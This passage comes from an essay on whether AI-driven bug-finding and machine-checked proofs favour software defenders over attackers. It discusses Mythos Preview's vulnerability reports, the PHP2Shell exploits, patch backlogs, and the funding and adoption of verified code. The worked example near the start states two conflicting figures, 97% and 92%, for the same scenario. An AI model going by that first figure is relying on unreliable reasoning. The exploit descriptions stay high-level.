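The projects haven't yet shown how easily the proofs can be updated when the programs change, which took a lot of work for seL4. One encouraging result is that Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the whole xv6 development to Lean after finishing the proof in Rocq.

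## Whether verified software would favour defenders

Many people who want to verify software with AI expect it to help defenders more than attackers. AI makes bugs easier for both sides to find, but an attacker can do little with a proof that a program has none. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to remove them all.
2. Finding and fixing flaws one by one never shows that none are left.
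3. A proof removes a whole class of flaws at once from the code it covers.
4. Defenders control the source code and can work on it before release, when attackers can't yet search it.

### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws of the same kind. The defender finds each one with probability 0.95 and fixes it, which leaves five on average. An attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.5. If exactly five are left, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is:

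```
1 − 0.5^5  ≈  97%
```

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender independently finds and fixes each with probability 0.95, and the attacker independently finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.5. Each flaw then has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of escaping the defender and being found by the attacker, so the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92%. Fixing 95% of the flaws therefore gives almost no protection. To reduce the attacker's chance to 5%, the defender would have to find each flaw with a probability of about 0.999.

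A proof about the whole program rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, provided its assumptions hold. If those flaws are evenly spread, a proof about only 80% of the code leaves 20 of every 100 in the unverified part.

| What the defender does | Flaws left on average | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the whole program | 5 | 92% |
| Proves 80% of it and ignores the rest | 20 | over 99.9% |
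| Proves 80% of it and searches the rest | 1 | 40% |
| Proves all of it | 0 | 0% |

Proving 80% of the code correct and ignoring the rest is worse than searching all of it for bugs, so people with a partial proof still need to search the unproved code.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.5. If both sides use the same AI model, the flaws the defender missed are the ones that model is bad at finding, so the attacker will probably miss most of them too. If the probability is 0.01 instead, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw falls to about 5%, even without any formal proof.

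The first premise is also too strong for well-designed systems, where one flaw often isn't enough. Suppose an attack needs a flaw in each of three layers, such as a browser, its sandbox and the operating system. An attacker with a 92% chance of getting through each layer succeeds 78% of the time. Proving that any one layer has no such flaw would stop the attack. In DARPA's helicopter exercise, for example, the verified kernel confined attackers who already controlled a virtual machine.

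### What Claude Mythos Preview found

The best evidence for the second premise comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. At first Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the bytes of a network connection with 32-bit integers, which wrap round to zero, and compares two of them by subtracting. This works only if the numbers are less than 2^31 apart. OpenBSD did not check that a number from the other machine was that close, so an attacker could send one that the comparisons placed both below one position in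 the data and above a later one. The kernel then wrote through a null pointer and crashed.

A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Reviewers had missed this bug for years, but an attempt to prove that the kernel never follows such a pointer would have failed at the missing check, as the proof about the copy routine did.

Firefox is an even clearer case of a search leaving many bugs unfound. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

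Mythos Preview was also much better than Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into attacks. Given five tries at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it wrote a working exploit in 181 of the 250 tries, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that Anthropic ran this test with Firefox's sandbox and other protections removed. Mythos Preview also tended to rate flaws as more severe than they were. It rated eight of the first 27 vulnerabilities with public identifiers as critical, but only one of the eight kept that rating after independent scoring.

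The third premise is true, but how much it helps depends on the type of flaw. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models have found. Of the roughly 95 with public CVE records, about seven in ten are memory errors, which a no-crash proof could rule out. The true share is probably lower, because Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors. The others include a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that billions of devices use, that made it possible to forge certificates, and one in the chat server Rocket.Chat that let people bypass the login and become administrators. A program could have either flaw and still be proved not to crash.

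The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because attackers can often study the same code as defenders. Anyone can read open-source code, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also reverse-engineer programs without the source. The defender's remaining advantage is that they can work on software before its release, which doesn't help with the enormous amount already in use.

### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

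Anthropic's figures show how far fixes have fallen behind. Help Net Security reported the May figures, and the November figures are from the dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three fixes a day. The share of reports with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled.

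The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports they received without an outside check may be false alarms. But the dashboard lists nearly 38,000 candidates, and outside firms have reviewed only 6,376. They confirmed 94% of those, though Help Net Security warns that the earlier reviews probably didn't cover a random sample. Anthropic and the firms have also confirmed many bugs that they haven't yet had time to report.

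Most of the delay in patching comes from people. In May Anthropic reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies patched their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Proofs add to this bottleneck at first. Claude's proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries, and the same maintainers have to deal with those too. Once a library has a proof, though, reports of memory errors in the covered code should stop, and a maintainer who still gets one can reasonably suspect a false alarm.

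### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that in 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, which nobody fixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits from two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains PHP, spent months preparing the largest web hosts before it released the fixes on 21 October.

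Some attackers started before the patches were released, with the first attempts on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details also leaked before the planned announcement. Whittaker nevertheless thinks that the details mostly stayed secret and that coordination prevented many break-ins.

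The mass attacks that he and others expected did not follow. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on 29 October that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. PHP2Shell let those attackers run commands on a firewall but didn't give them full control, so they combined it with a Linux flaw. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted. At the end of October, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported no known break-ins at WordPress sites, although more than 22.6 million PHP installations were potentially vulnerable.

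Both flaws were memory errors, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). In one, PHP corrupted its memory when it ran out of space, and in the other, it used memory it had already freed. In 2024 people had to judge whether anyone could exploit the bugs they had found, and they were wrong. A proof of memory safety doesn't depend on that judgement, because the theorem is false while the bug exists, whether or not anyone knows how to exploit it.

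Even so, a proof would have exposed the first flaw only if its machine model allowed memory to run out, and some models don't.

In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another flaw had reopened the attack route PHP2Shell used. If PHP is interrupted while overwriting a user's session, PHP may rebuild program objects from data that an attacker controls. This is good evidence that fixing one bug at a time doesn't close a route permanently. But the flaw looks more like a logic error than a memory error, so a proof that PHP cannot crash might not have ruled it out either.

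### Whether bug-finding is enough without proofs

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run even without proofs. Fuzzers helped attackers find bugs, as people feared when the tools first came into wide use, but they helped defenders more, partly through projects such as OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues expect developers to use language models in the same way, to fix bugs before releasing code.

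In a forum thread that equeue started about their post, a commenter who says they created the fuzzer afl-fuzz largely agrees. The commenter estimates that fuzzers and similar tools had already automated at least 80% of the search for vulnerabilities, and doubts that AI is a fundamental turning point, because defenders can run the same tools first. In *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, which gives this view some support.

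Bug-finding also has the practical advantage of not requiring a specification, and a good searcher can notice a broken login check that no theorem covers. It already works on browsers, whereas nobody can yet say what a full proof about a browser would prove.

The main weakness of this view is that AI models keep improving. A defender who has searched with the best model of April may be safe from attackers who have the same model. In the example with 100 flaws, the attacker's overall chance in that case was about 5%. But if a new model raises the chance of finding each remaining flaw from 0.01 to 0.5, the overall chance rises to 92%, even though the program hasn't changed. The defender then has to search again with the new model and get users to install the fixes before attackers have that model. Project Glasswing was roughly meant to give defenders this head start, but the company with the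 best model next time may not offer one.

If the proof checker and the machine model are correct, even a much better attacker can't find a memory error in code that has been proved memory-safe. Fuzzing may also be a misleading precedent. Fuzzers mostly find crashes, and people then have to write the exploits, whereas Mythos Preview can do both.

Developers can combine searching for bugs with proof. Searching is better for large programs with vague requirements, and proof is better for small pieces of exposed code that will stay in use for years.

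### Ways round the verified code

If one part of a system becomes harder to attack, attackers will try another, such as looking for flaws in unverified components, stealing a password, or tricking an employee. The afl-fuzz commenter worries more about this than about software bugs, because AI can try every way into a large organisation with little effort, including through everyone who works there. Anthropic describes a case at a bank in Project Glasswing in which somebody took over a customer's email account, made fake phone calls, and tried to have $1.5 million transferred. Mythos Preview helped the bank stop the payment. A proof about the bank's software would not have stopped it, because the software would have been working as intended.

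Attackers can switch to deception, so verification probably won't end hacking, but having to switch can still put them at a disadvantage. A flaw in PHP potentially exposed millions of machines at once, without anyone having to make a mistake at the time of the attack. Deception usually has to work on particular people, though AI is reducing the effort this takes. A stolen password is also more useful to an attacker who can combine it with a software flaw to get further into a network. A verified kernel or access-control system can limit the thief to whatever the password's owner was allowed to do.

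Missing or failed proofs may also help attackers. If a project publishes proofs for 80 of its 100 entry points, attackers will start with the other 20. Galois has promised to publish where its tools fall short if its WireGuard proof fails, and one of those places could contain a real bug. Attackers can also run proof tools on public code.

Defenders can reduce this risk by investigating failures privately and publishing them after the fix. Anthropic already does something similar with ordinary bugs. Its dashboard at first publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets readers check later that the company hasn't altered the details. A failed proof is also a much poorer guide for attackers than a bug report, because the property may be true but hard to prove. The risk is greatest for code whose owners can't fix it quickly.

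### Getting people to use it

A verified program protects only those who install it. Arghire reported that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the fixes came out. The firewalls in the suspected Chinese campaign also seem to have run an old operating system, according to *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Owners who don't install a two-line security fix are even less likely to replace a whole component. For some old equipment, the best option may be to put a verified gateway in front of it, as ARIA suggests. For new equipment, unreliable updates make verification more attractive, because code with fewer flaws needs fewer urgent patches.

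Developers may not want verified code either. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes miTLS, a verified library for secure web connections that researchers developed over ten years. Few people adopted it. Its functions differ from those of the much more popular OpenSSL, so developers would have had to rewrite their applications. Differences in coding style also made it harder for Firefox to adopt HACL\*. Other verified code needs unusual compilers, doesn't run on every platform, or is hard for a team without proof experience to modify.

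AI should help with many of these problems. It can give a new library the same functions as the old one, match a project's style, and repair proofs after a change. But maintainers already struggling with bug reports may reasonably refuse an AI-written replacement of tens of thousands of lines, because the proof covers only what somebody specified and the maintainers are responsible for everything else. Users still ran into regressions after Bun's port to Rust, even though the port had an excellent test suite.

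Proofs about existing binaries require much less of maintainers. Claude's proofs are enormous, but they don't have to go into the library's own code. The maintainers only have to accept the bug fixes, and other people can store and recheck the proofs. The difficulty returns with the next release, when somebody has to update the proofs.

Funding is another problem. Suppose a proof about a library costs $1 million and saves each of 1,000 companies $10,000. Together they would gain $10 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that cheaper AI only partly solves this. If the proof's cost fell to $5,000, any of the companies might pay. At $50,000 they would still need to cooperate, even though the proof would be worth 200 times its price.

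### Why attackers may gain first

Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may have the advantage in the short term, especially if AI companies release their models carelessly. Another commenter in equeue's thread explains that exploits suit AI so well because they only have to work, and don't have to be maintained or readable. A fix has to work for every user, be accepted by a maintainer, and be installed on each machine.

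Fixes can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Mythos Preview can turn flaws of this kind into working exploits, and one forum commenter expects the time between a patch and the first attacks to shrink to a few minutes. That is a guess, but mass activity against PHP did begin shortly after the fixes came out. A large verification project would add to the problem for a while, because each bug it exposed would lead to another patch for attackers to study.

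How long this period lasts depends more on how quickly people install new software than on how quickly it can be verified. DeepMind's team needed four weeks for its Signal proof, while millions of servers may run old software for years. In the meantime, Anthropic recommends measures that don't rely on any particular patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second identity check at login, and detailed logs. It also wants developers to release fixes faster and make them easier to install.

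### What to verify first

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests choosing by size. Based on limited data from seL4, it assumes that effort grows with the square of a program's length:

```
person-years  =  20 × (lines of code / 10,000)^2  ÷  speed-up from AI
```

With a tenfold speed-up, 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years. The essay assumes that no one would spend more than 7,500 person-years, an old estimate of the work that went into Linux. That would limit projects to about 600,000 lines, which rules out Linux (40 million lines) and Chrome (50 million). The essay recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as zlib, SQLite, the download library libcurl, and two programs that run virtual machines, KVM and Amazon's Firecracker.

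The estimate already looks too pessimistic. The essay gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years. By its formula, a kernel the size of xv6 would take almost nine person-years without AI, but two people did it with AI in 102 days, a speed-up of at least 15 times. The formula is also based on a detailed specification of a kernel, so it probably overestimates the effort for a property such as "never crashes", which takes about as long to state for a large library as for a small one.

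The choice depends on more than size, because flaws are not spread evenly and attackers can't reach all of them. When Carlini and colleagues search a project, they first ask Claude to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to have interesting bugs. A file that defines constants gets 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get 5. The same ranking would work for choosing which files to prove. If the most exposed fifth of a program held 80 of its 100 flaws, proving only that fifth and searching the rest would reduce the attacker's chance to 40%, the same as proving four-fifths of a program whose flaws are spread evenly.

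By that standard, parsers and code that handles requests before login should come first. Code that isolates other programs, such as kernels and virtual machine monitors, should also rank high because it limits the damage from flaws elsewhere. Firecracker, for example, is a virtual machine monitor written in Rust, yet Anthropic's dashboard lists a serious flaw in it that could let a program inside a virtual machine write to the host's memory.

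### Who would pay, and whether rules would help

So far the money comes mostly from governments, charities and AI companies, and it can be modest even for software that most websites need, such as PHP. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that it was setting up a security team with a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had funded a security audit of PHP the year before, but the PHP2Shell flaws remained afterwards. Whittaker reports that the foundation now receives more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors.

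Grants for proofs should probably include money for adoption. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders start with a concrete plan for getting people to use the verified code. For a library, this might mean paying the existing maintainers to review the specification and keep the proof up to date, rather than paying outsiders to write a rival library that nobody installs.

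Liability rules could change companies' incentives. At present, as Kleppmann notes, users bear much of the cost of bugs. If a firewall maker had to pay for break-ins that a feasible proof would have prevented, it would have a reason to verify the components it ships, including open-source ones such as PHP. The liability would have to fall on companies that sell products, because volunteers earn nothing from their code and many would stop publishing it if users could sue them.

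Courts would also find it hard to decide which proofs were feasible, because the range of feasible proofs has changed within a year. A rule written in 2025 might have excused nearly everyone, and one written now could be out of date before it takes effect.

Government purchasing is probably an easier place to start. Agencies can already move quickly when required. In the last week of October, the US government added the PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies a few days to install the fixes. An agency buying software could ask for a machine-checked proof that a product's parsers never crash or write outside their memory, and recheck the proof without trusting the seller. One large customer might be able to fund work that benefits all other users of the same parser.

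Sellers might look for the cheapest way to qualify as "verified", so a contract would have to name the property proved, the exact version of the binary, and everything the buyer still has to trust. It should also require the seller to rerun the proofs for every release. A buyer who had asked Cryspen only for a certificate would not have known that the normal build of its libcrux library skipped some of the proofs.
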